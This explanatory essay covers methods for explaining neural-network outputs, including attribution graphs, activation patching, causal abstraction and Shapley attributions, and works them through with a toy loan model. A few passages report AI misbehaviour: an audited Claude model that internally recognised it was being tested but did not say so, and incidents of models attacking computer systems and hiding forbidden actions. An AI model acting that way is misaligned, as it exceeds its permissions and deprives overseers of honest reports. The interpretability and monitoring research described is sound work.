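Many of the method's failures involve attention. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A to C, Haiku correctly chose B. The graph traces this choice to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right answer, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had activated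 the features for refusal.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, and sometimes these are the ones that matter. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and the names of well-known people suppress them. Explaining why the model makes up an answer requires explaining why these features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about the basketball player Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Why the model answered in one case but not the other is again a contrastive question, and a graph of one prompt can't answer it.

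The copy may also reach its results by a different path from the original. When completing an analogy about Copenhagen, a copy built from separate transcoders for each layer used a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model uses a chain, the graph misrepresents it. Georg Lange and colleagues argued in 2026, in a post cited by *Circuit-Diff* (2026), that training encourages cross-layer transcoders to learn unfaithful circuits. This is plausible because one feature that serves many layers will often incur a smaller training penalty than a chain of features with the same effect.

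Ameisen and colleagues measured the mismatch between the copy and the original by making the same changes in both. The effects were still reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A claim that one feature feeds another nearby is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain of features.

### What one graph explains

An attribution graph explains why one token was likely at one point in one text, so an answer of 500 tokens would need 500 graphs. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced reader usually gets the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours, not counting the experiments. At that rate, reading all 500 would take 500 to 1,000 hours, compared with the 30 million years estimated earlier for the raw trace. In practice, researchers choose a token that decides the answer, such as "Austin". When a model picks its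 tokens at random, the graph explains the probabilities but not the pick. The 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65% as Michael Jordan's sport, so the same internal steps would sometimes have led to a different word.

In Machamer and colleagues' terms, the error terms make the graph a sketch of a mechanism rather than a schema. Strictly speaking, the mechanism it sketches is the copy's. Only claims confirmed by intervening on the original model are evidence of how that model produced its answer. In the Dallas example, the claim that the Texas features affected the choice of capital was confirmed this way, but not every arrow in the diagram was.

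The labels are another source of error. Even with addition, the researchers made numerous mistakes when they judged features only by example texts. They thought the feature for adding 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable in areas such as refusals, where nobody can check a feature against every possible case. Labels can also be too coarse. Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active in all twelve, so a group of features labelled "say during" would be partly the researchers' creation.

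Despite these limits, a graph can give the kind of explanation a user might want. In one example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right abdomen. Haiku suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active, and the patient's pregnancy contributed most to them. When the researchers inhibited these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented. A doctor could use this information to judge the advice. In a similar case of a man with swollen ankles, the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the possible diagnoses.

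### Replications and a challenge from the neurons

In May 2025, Anthropic released open tools for making attribution graphs. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the software. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which had taken a lot of resources to build. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses traced graphs to check models' written reasoning.

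*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Google's Gemma 3 that takes both images and text. Human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph, which is one of the most subjective steps.

Some researchers doubt that a copy is needed at all. The usual argument for one is superposition, the theory that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and therefore spread unrelated concepts over the same neurons. Nick Cammarata, who helped to study the image classifier InceptionV1, used to believe this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire that he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that the field misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata reports that 99–100% were in a version with later design improvements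 and the same size and training data.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, finding that neurons have short descriptions and predictable behaviour. In a response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) highlights their result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. According to the response, nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on models whose designs are secret.

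If Goodfire is right, a graph could use the model's own neurons as nodes and would need no error terms for a faulty copy. But Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, and found that transcoder features did better on all their measures of quality. Goodfire's researchers used newer methods for describing neurons, which may account for the difference. Neither result solves the problem of attention, and a person or a program still has to label the neurons.

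### Translating activity into text

Other tools describe a model's internal activity directly in words, without building a graph. *LatentQA*, for example, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it runs. The training data pairs activations with questions and answers about them.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such a collection. They train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in ordinary language, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description is judged to be. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this technique to audit it and found cases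 in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but did not say so. They checked these findings with independent methods.

Such checks are necessary because the training does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, it could lead the two copies to use wording that helps rebuild the numbers but misleads human readers. Even a correct description may be irrelevant to the output. For example, the tool can show that a model has inferred a user's gender, but that inference may not have affected the answer.

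*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which gives single words instead of descriptions. A Jacobian is a table of how much small changes in one set of numbers would change another. The lens averages many of these tables to identify the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given layer, even if it never writes them. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings. This version found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

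These tools are much quicker to read than a graph, but they show states, not the connections between them. If a lens displayed "Texas" halfway through the Dallas prompt, it would not show that Dallas had activated Texas or that Texas had led to Austin. Establishing those links would still require interventions, which Gurnee and colleagues do perform on the concepts they find.

### Is tracing worth pursuing?

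Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work that directly solves problems on the way to safe AI. In a talk summarised as *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cited research on whether a Claude model could tell it was being tested. In that research, steering the model by adding a pattern to its internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

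A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now focuses on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult and that translating activity into text looks more tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, though they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

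Newer models have made this work more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may miss more by reading only what it writes. Lindsey also wants to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, which often requires knowing what was going on inside the model when it acted. So the team has given less priority to explaining whole models, but explaining single outputs has, if anything, become more important to it.

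Some critics think the whole aim is a mistake. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an overview of this research, lists several critiques, including *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Anthropic's results lend some support to this view. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding is the models' enormous complexity, and that a faithful description would apparently require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". If a network combines a huge number of small influences, any account short enough to read has to omit most of them, and the omitted ones may matter. A simple account like the one about Texas would then be partly a result of researchers looking for something readable.

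On Neuronpedia, Jack Lindsey, Neel Nanda and Tom McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology. Nobody programmed the mechanisms of AI models or living things, and partial knowledge of them can still be useful, as it was with scurvy. By this standard, the Texas features can be a useful partial explanation of the answer "Austin" if interventions confirm that they affected it.

Tracing can also show that a researcher's guess was wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".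 In a related test, changing the planned word affected the ending only if they intervened at the line break. They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

This is a good argument for using graphs to find hypotheses about single outputs, which researchers can then test on the original model. It gives less support to tracing a model to prove it safe. Lindsey and colleagues say their method would quite probably miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the model had none.

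## How can one tell whether the described steps are the real ones?

A genuine trace needs no testing, because it records what the computer did. A description short enough to read, such as an attribution graph or the claim that a model reached its answer via Texas, is a hypothesis about the computation. Outputs alone rarely show whether the hypothesis is true, because different calculations can produce the same outputs. So researchers change values inside the network and check whether the network responds as the description predicts. These tests rule out many false descriptions, but several incompatible ones may pass. Some researchers then prefer the simplest, while others report all of them or deny that only one can be true.

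### The same scores by different steps

Suppose a rival bank decides on loans with a different network:

- g1 = max(0, x2 − x1)
- g2 = max(0, 1 − x2)
- s = 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3 + 2·g1 − 3·g2

Unit g1 measures how far debt exceeds income, and g2 measures how far debt falls short of €10,000. The other terms use the inputs directly. This network gives every applicant the same score as the original because max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), so h1 = x1 − x2 + g1 and h2 = x2 − 1 + g2. Substituting these into the original formula, 2·h1 − 3·h2, gives the rival's formula.

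For the refused applicant, (3, 2), both of the rival's hidden units are at zero, and the other terms again give a score of −1. Both banks refuse her, but by different steps. Silencing h2 would get her the loan at the first bank, while silencing g1, g2 or both would change nothing at the rival. "The unit for large debts brought about the refusal" is therefore true only of the first bank, since the rival has no such unit.

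The two networks would be indistinguishable in exact arithmetic, whatever applicants and scores one compared, but on a real computer a single applicant can be enough to tell them apart. The first bank's computer refused the woman with an income of €25,000 and a debt of €16,000 because rounding pushed her score slightly below 0. The rival's computer calculates 5 − 8 + 3 as exactly 0 and accepts her. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for clues of this kind, since a system's behaviour in edge cases can point to a particular algorithm. But this clue helps only someone who is already considering both formulas.

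If a network is small enough, reading its weights would show whether the described steps are the real ones. Reading them does not show which short description fits a large model, so researchers have to test descriptions by intervening on the model.

### Removing parts and swapping values

The simplest internal test is to remove a part, which means replacing its value with another, such as zero, the part's average value or its value on another input. For the refused applicant, setting h2 to zero reverses the decision, but setting it to a customer average of, say, 0.8 would not. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) warns that this choice can change which parts a study finds.

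Removal can also miss a part that has a backup. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the field's statistical habits, gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal parts A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Removing either part alone doesn't change the output because the other still copies X. If researchers instead keep only the parts named in an explanation and set the rest to zero, "only A", "only B" and "A and B" all reproduce the output. Choosing the smallest explanation then leaves "only A" and "only B", each of which wrongly omits the other part.

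Researchers can settle the question by swapping in a value from another input. When X is 0, both parts are 0. If they then set A to 1, its value when X is 1, the output becomes 1. If the output depended only on B, it would stay 0. The same swap on B shows that the output doesn't depend only on A.

Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention or activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, store the internal values, and then rerun it on one input with one value taken from the other run. The result can depend on which run receives the value. This year the refused applicant has h1 = 1 and h2 = 1. Last year, when she owed €10,000 and the bank accepted her, she had h1 = 2 and h2 = 0. Putting either of last year's values into this year's calculation turns the refusal into an acceptance, with a score of 1 if h1 is replaced and 2 if h2 is replaced. Putting either of this year's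 values alone into last year's calculation leaves her accepted.

These tests also rest on assumptions that researchers rarely state. *Position* (2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen parts cover all the causal routes, patching them does not activate a dormant route, and the measured behaviour reflects the property of interest. In 2023, for example, Kevin Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to explain how it picks the right name in a sentence. They did not state the assumption that these heads covered every route.

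### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

Philosophers have long asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a program. An early answer was that someone must be able to map the system's states onto the program's states so that the transitions match. Critics objected that this condition was far too easy to meet. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts must also have the same causal relations to one another as the program's parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this idea precise. A network L implements an algorithm H if, for every relevant intervention i on the network,

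τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with ω(i))

Here τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω does the same for interventions. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

As shown earlier, the original loan network's formulas simplify to 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3 for anyone who owes at least €10,000 and earns at least as much as they owe. Suppose a bank employee claims that this tally of points describes the network's actual steps. To test the claim, we can match h1 to income and h2 to debt, then replace the refused applicant's h2 with its value from last year. The tally predicts a score of 6 − 5 + 3 = 4, but the network gives 2, so the tally doesn't describe the network's steps, even though it gave the right scores. The account "reward surplus income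 and penalise debt above €10,000" passes the test because h1 and h2 represent exactly those quantities.

However, an algorithm's variables need not correspond to single units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two units together represent whether two inputs are equal. One can also combine the units of the loan network. For the applicants the tally covers, h2 + 1 is the debt and h1 + h2 + 1 is the income. If researchers swap these combinations instead of single units, the tally passes. Pairing this year's income with last year's debt requires h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, which gives the network a score of 4, as predicted. Whether the first bank's network adds up income and debt points therefore depends on which translations one allows. The rival's network needs no special translation, since the tally's terms appear in its formula.

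For large models, distributed alignment search trains a translation so that as many swaps as possible have the effects the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that do is called the interchange intervention accuracy. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with making such tests practical for large language models.

Average accuracy does not show whether the algorithm holds for a particular input. To check this, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs among which swapping internal values produces the results the algorithm predicts, then training a classifier to sort new inputs into these groups. In the loan network, the tally would hold for the refused applicant but not for someone with no income and a debt of €20,000, to whom it gives −7 points instead of −3.

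### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to let them test every candidate explanation. Several circuits (sets of parts and connections that can do the task on their own) reproduced the same network's outputs, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network, and one algorithm matched several places in it.

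Work by Bayat Makou and colleagues suggests that some of this variety is superficial. In their copying task, a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. They sorted tokens into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a mixed control group. For each of these five conditions, they ran an automatic circuit search three times on each of five models from Pythia, a family of open research models, producing 75 circuits.

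The circuits for different frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger, but this may not mean that the models handled rare and common tokens differently. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and researchers could exchange internal values between bands. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits. The search deletes connections one at a time, and when several can do the same job, small differences determine which remain.

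Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, to check that their tests could detect real differences, and the tests distinguished the two rules. The study is therefore good evidence that different circuits can belong to one mechanism, at least for simple copying, though the researchers did not look for differences inside the components. A person explaining a single answer should put little weight on a connection that turns up in only one search.

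A circuit's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every part in the circuit, including those the search deleted. In this experiment, keeping them raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) puts all alignments that lead to the same interpretation into one class to avoid counting the same explanation twice.

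### Translations that do the work themselves

Combining units made the tally pass, and more complicated translations can make almost anything pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the translation may be any reversible function, every algorithm matches every network that solves the task. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input and can be set to produce any given output. Roughly speaking, the network then passes the test because the translation identifies the input, works out what the algorithm would answer, and chooses internal values that lead to this answer.

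Experiments showed that software can find such translations. In one task, a sentence mentions two people, one of whom gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a complex translation, an algorithm for this task matched Pythia models perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler translations became sufficient. Linear translations, which just add up multiples of the internal values, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

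One response to this is to allow only linear translations, though Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify that restriction, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. Testing a translation on new material is a useful check, but not a decisive one. The match was poor when the test sentences contained names that were absent from the data used to train the translation, yet some of the complex translations did work on unseen inputs. Geiger and colleagues also connect the question of which translations to accept with generalisation and prediction.

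Linear translations can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes translations that join two unrelated values inside a network, one that distinguishes inputs and another that affects the output.

Suppose the loan network has an extra unit, k, which records gender as −1 for men and 1 for women, and which nothing else in the network uses. A man with an income of €20,000 and a debt of €10,000 has k = −1, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, so he scores 2. A woman with the same finances has k = 1 and also scores 2. A researcher now changes the man's k + h2 from −1 to the woman's value of 1, but leaves his k − h2 at −1. This makes h2 equal to 1, so the man's score falls to −1 and the bank refuses him. The change makes the network appear to penalise women, although no connection leads out of k.

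Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the swap tests is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be faithful. In the loan network, one can expose the trick by checking h2, which was 0 for both people. This is much harder in a large model, because it is difficult even to define when two directions in a layer are causally unrelated.

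### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls an analysis a "dead salmon" if it returns an explanation of a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Researchers have reported such results on networks with random weights for saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction.

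One of the paper's own experiments uses probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values. Probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, could tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance at every layer. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on the same layer of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network probably passes on enough information about the words in a review for a probe to beat chance. A probe can therefore succeed even if the model has not computed anything about sentiment.

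The proposed remedy is to treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which candidates they considered and how they measured errors. They would also report how uncertain the result is and compare it with results from random networks. The comparison need not take much computation, since 20 random copies are enough to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. If several explanations do equally well, researchers should report all of them.

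Comparison with random networks is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It can expose a method that finds structure in any network, but researchers need more varied interventions to tell whether "only A" or "only B" is correct. This is a problem for explanations of single outputs, because the fewer questions an explanation has to answer, the more alternatives there are that answer them equally well. Someone who tests an account of the loan network only on this year's application can rule out fewer alternatives than someone who also tests it on last year's.

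### Choosing by simplicity and precision

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer those with qualities called "explanatory virtues". Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, want interpretability researchers to do the same. They start from two studies that explained the same model by incompatible mechanisms, though both explanations had seemed valid. They regard the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not merely as matters of taste.

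An explanation is accurate if it makes the observed data probable, and precise if it makes narrow predictions that could easily have turned out wrong. It is fruitful if it also predicts data that nobody had when it was proposed. Simplicity can mean that the explanation mentions few things, that its description is short, or that a short computer program could generate it.

A good explanation should also be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express it as a balance between accuracy and complexity:

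hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve this balance. The supposed income requirement of €35,000 is easy to vary. When someone with a lower income and a debt of €10,000 gets a loan, defenders of the requirement can add an exception for that debt, then another for debts of €15,000, and so on.

Simplicity is a less reliable guide when outputs are the only evidence. Both loan networks have two hidden units, but the original has the shorter formulas, so anyone who chose the shorter description would be right about the first bank but not the rival. Simplicity is more useful for choosing between descriptions that have already passed internal tests, though even then it may not be enough. For example, "only A" and "only B" are equally simple, so a preference that treats A and B alike gives no reason to choose either one.

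Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how accurate a model is. A better explanation gives a stronger guarantee with less calculation, so the method favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. In 2025 nobody knew how to obtain useful guarantees for much larger models. The guarantees also concern performance across many inputs, so an explanation could support a strong guarantee and still be wrong about the particular output being explained.

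### One real algorithm or several true accounts?

Realists believe that a network carries out a particular algorithm whether or not anyone can identify it. In their earlier paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that an account's faithfulness to them is well defined. The example of the two banks supports part of this view. The claim that the rival's network has a unit for large debts is false, however useful it might be. If several accounts still fit the evidence, a realist can say that the evidence is incomplete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this position is coherent, but points out that realists then need evidence that singles out one algorithm.

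Different accounts of the steps can fit the same network even when no evidence is missing. Everything about the first bank's network is known, yet under one translation it passes as a system that rewards surplus income and penalises large debts, and under another as one that adds up income and debt points. Choosing between these accounts depends on what should count as a step, which remains an open question.

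Williams and colleagues would expect this, since they reject the idea of a single true decomposition. They see causal abstraction as a formal version of this pluralism, because it lets descriptions at different levels serve different purposes.

But accounts can be true together only if they are compatible. The two descriptions of the first bank's network are compatible, because simple algebra converts one into the other for the applicants both cover. "Only A" and "only B" contradict each other, and the two mechanisms that Ayonrinde and Jaburi begin with apparently do too. A pluralist has to reject at least one account in each of the last two pairs, and needs the same experiments as a realist to find out which.

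## Can an output be explained without describing the steps?

"With €2,000 less debt you would have got the loan" seems to explain the refusal without describing any step of the calculation. According to one influential theory it does, because explaining an outcome means showing what the outcome depends on. Counterfactual explanations like this one and feature attributions are two popular ways of explaining AI outputs. Both leave out the steps, so they suit models too large to read. But attributions are often a poor guide to how changing the input would change the output, and neither method can distinguish between two models that reach the same results in different ways.

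### What the outcome depends on

The philosopher James Woodward set out the interventionist theory of explanation in 2003. An intervention on a variable X changes X without disturbing anything else that affects the outcome Y, except through X. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An explanation of Y's actual value gives the actual value of X and a generalisation that connects values of X with values of Y. The generalisation must be at least roughly true, and it must correctly describe both the actual case and at least one case in which an intervention on X leads to a different Y.

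This theory handles two problems with the deductive theory. Removing the spell from hexed salt would not stop it dissolving, so the spell does not explain why the salt dissolves. Overwriting the applicant's score by hand would not change her debt, so the score does not explain the debt.

Woodward also accepts explanations that mechanists would reject, such as the rule that anyone who owes €20,000 needs an income of at least €35,000. In his view, this rule and the applicant's income of €30,000 together explain why she was refused, because the rule correctly predicts what the decision would have been if her income had been higher.

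Buijsman applies Woodward's theory to AI and argues that a counterfactual without a generalisation explains little. "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" helps because we know that fast objects break glass. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" may also be true, since the ball would have dropped to the ground first, but it baffles anyone who doesn't think of gravity. Similarly, an image classifier labelled a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana, but classified the same picture correctly when the shovel was red or blue. This difference makes sense only with a generalisation, perhaps that the classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures as bananas.

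An experiment by van der Waa and colleagues partly supports this view. It used a system that gave advice on insulin doses. People who saw two example cases with each piece of advice understood the system no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the deciding factor, but no better at predicting the system's advice. The researchers suspected that their rules were too narrow because each covered a single decision.

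Woodward's definition also requires an explanation to contrast both the cause and the outcome with an alternative. For example, the bank refused her *rather than accepting her* because her income was €30,000 *rather than €35,000*. Saliency maps supply neither alternative, so Buijsman considers them useful for finding faults, such as a classifier that relies on the sky to detect tanks, but not full explanations.

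### When is such an explanation deep?

Buijsman considers an explanation deeper if it correctly answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different. His three criteria are abstraction, scope and accuracy.

In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because the patch was red" is more abstract than "because it was scarlet", and it is a better explanation because the second wrongly implies that the pigeon would not have pecked at a crimson patch. However, an explanation can be too abstract. "Because something stimulated it" covers food and tickles on the chin as well as red patches, and these had nothing to do with this peck. In the loan case, "she owed more than €18,000" is more abstract than "she owed €20,000", and she can infer from it that paying off €1,000 would not have helped.

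Scope is the range of cases that the generalisation covers. The rule about an income of €35,000 covers only people who owe €20,000, whereas the tally 2·x1 − 5·x2 + 3 also covers many people with other debts. Buijsman also counts other models towards scope. One classifier recognised a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The explanation is that models pick up irrelevant features that correlate with the right label in the training data. This explanation also fits a hiring model that rejects women.

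Accuracy is how closely the generalisation matches the model's real outputs. A list of every possible applicant with her score would be perfectly accurate and leave nobody out, but it would have so little abstraction that no one could learn much from it. A small decision tree may explain more than a large one that is slightly more accurate, though how much accuracy to give up is a matter of judgement.

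None of these criteria favours leaving out the steps for its own sake. The loan network's own formulas are short, cover every applicant and are exact apart from rounding. Explanations without steps become attractive when a model has no formulas this short.

### The nearest input with another output

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. The CJEU later suggested something similar in CK's case. Such an explanation states that the model returned a certain score because some variables had certain values, and that it would have returned another score if those values alone had been different.

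To find one, a computer keeps the model fixed and searches for the input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, x is the actual input, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes to the input. The computer repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′.

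For the applicant (3, 2) and a desired score of 0, a debt of 1.8 works, since 2·1.2 − 3·0.8 = 0. So does an income of 3.5, since 2·1.5 − 3·1 = 0. Which of them is nearer depends on d:

- If d adds up the changes in euros, paying off €2,000 is nearer than earning €5,000 more.
- If d is the straight-line distance, the nearest solution mixes the two: about €690 more income and €1,720 less debt.
- Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount by which people typically differ in that feature. If this is €15,000 for income and €5,000 for debt, the extra income counts as 0.33 and the repayment as 0.4, so the extra income is nearer.

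The choice of distance measure d can determine whether the advice is sensible or absurd. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With unscaled straight-line distance, the student would have needed an impossible grade average of 8.4 to get an average prediction. With the scaled measure, the same grades and an exam score of 34.9 were enough. In image recognition, the nearest picture with another label often differs from the original by changes too small to see, so it would explain nothing to a viewer.

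No formula for d can measure how hard a change is for a particular person. An applicant with savings could pay off €2,000 tomorrow, while one who expects a promotion may prefer to hear about income. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals and taking into account what the person can change. The bank should therefore tell the applicant about both the debt change and the income change. Ideally, it would also say that €1,000 of debt counts as much as €2,500 of income. This is the kind of generalisation that Buijsman asks for, and it would let the applicant work out other combinations, such as paying off €1,000 and earning €2,500 more.

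Both pieces of advice assume that nothing else changes. If she borrows €1,000 for a course that raises her income by €5,000, her score will be −0.5 and the bank will refuse her again. The advice also has to hold for the program, not just the formulas. At a debt of exactly €18,000, rounding pushes her score just below 0, so the bank's computer would still refuse her until she paid off one more cent. Anyone who ran the program on the new input would see the refusal, even without knowing that rounding caused it.

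### Dividing the score between income and debt

Feature attribution gives every input a number for its share in the output. The most studied method comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants, and in 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee built SHAP, a widely used set of tools, on his formula. As Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, present it, feature i contributes

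φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of features that do not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and d is now the total number of features. In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have those of a comparison applicant. Feature i's contribution is then found by switching the features one at a time from the comparison applicant's values to the real applicant's, noting how much the output changes when i is switched, and averaging that change over all possible orders.

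Two features can be switched in only two orders. Suppose the comparison applicant is (4, 1), whose score is 6. Switching income first lowers the score from 6 to 4, and switching it second lowers the score from 1 to −1, so income contributes −2. Switching debt first lowers the score from 6 to 1, and switching it second lowers the score from 4 to −1, so debt contributes −5. The contributions add up to −7, the whole difference between the two applicants' scores.

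For the comparison applicant (2, 0), whose score is 4, switching income adds 2 points in either order (from 4 to 6 or from −3 to −1), and switching debt subtracts 7 (from 4 to −3 or from 6 to −1). If the comparison applicant has neither income nor debt, the order matters, because income adds 6 points if switched first but only 2 if switched second. The formula credits income with the average, 4.

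| Comparison applicant | Their score | Income contributes | Debt contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 6 | −2 | −5 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | +2 | −7 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | +4 | −5 |

Her income counts against her in the top row and in her favour in the others, although she and the network are the same throughout. Each row is a correct answer to a different contrastive question. She scored lower than (4, 1) partly because she earns less, and lower than (2, 0) despite earning more. Sarpong and Commey reach the same conclusion from a similar example and want researchers to report the comparison along with the numbers.

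Shapley proved that only his formula meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable participants get equal shares, participants who never make a difference get nothing, and the shares from two combined games are the sums of the separate shares. These conditions determine the shares only after someone has chosen v. Calculating the shares exactly requires 2ᵈ values of v for d features, which is generally impractical for more than 20 features, so many tools estimate the shares from samples.

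Even an exact number for each feature may hide how that feature's effect varies. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give the example of someone who thinks a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. She will assume it lost a wing if she is told it has three, but may decide it is a fly if she is told it has two. She would believe it is a spider only if she were told both that it has eight legs and that it has no wings. No single weight for wings can express these different effects. Similarly, extra income raises the score in the loan network only once income exceeds debt.

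### How far can one trust attributions?

SHAP usually averages over many comparison cases. If half of them were like (4, 1) and half like (2, 0), income would contribute 0 to the applicant's score and debt would contribute −6. She might conclude that her income made no difference, even though €5,000 more income would have got her the loan.

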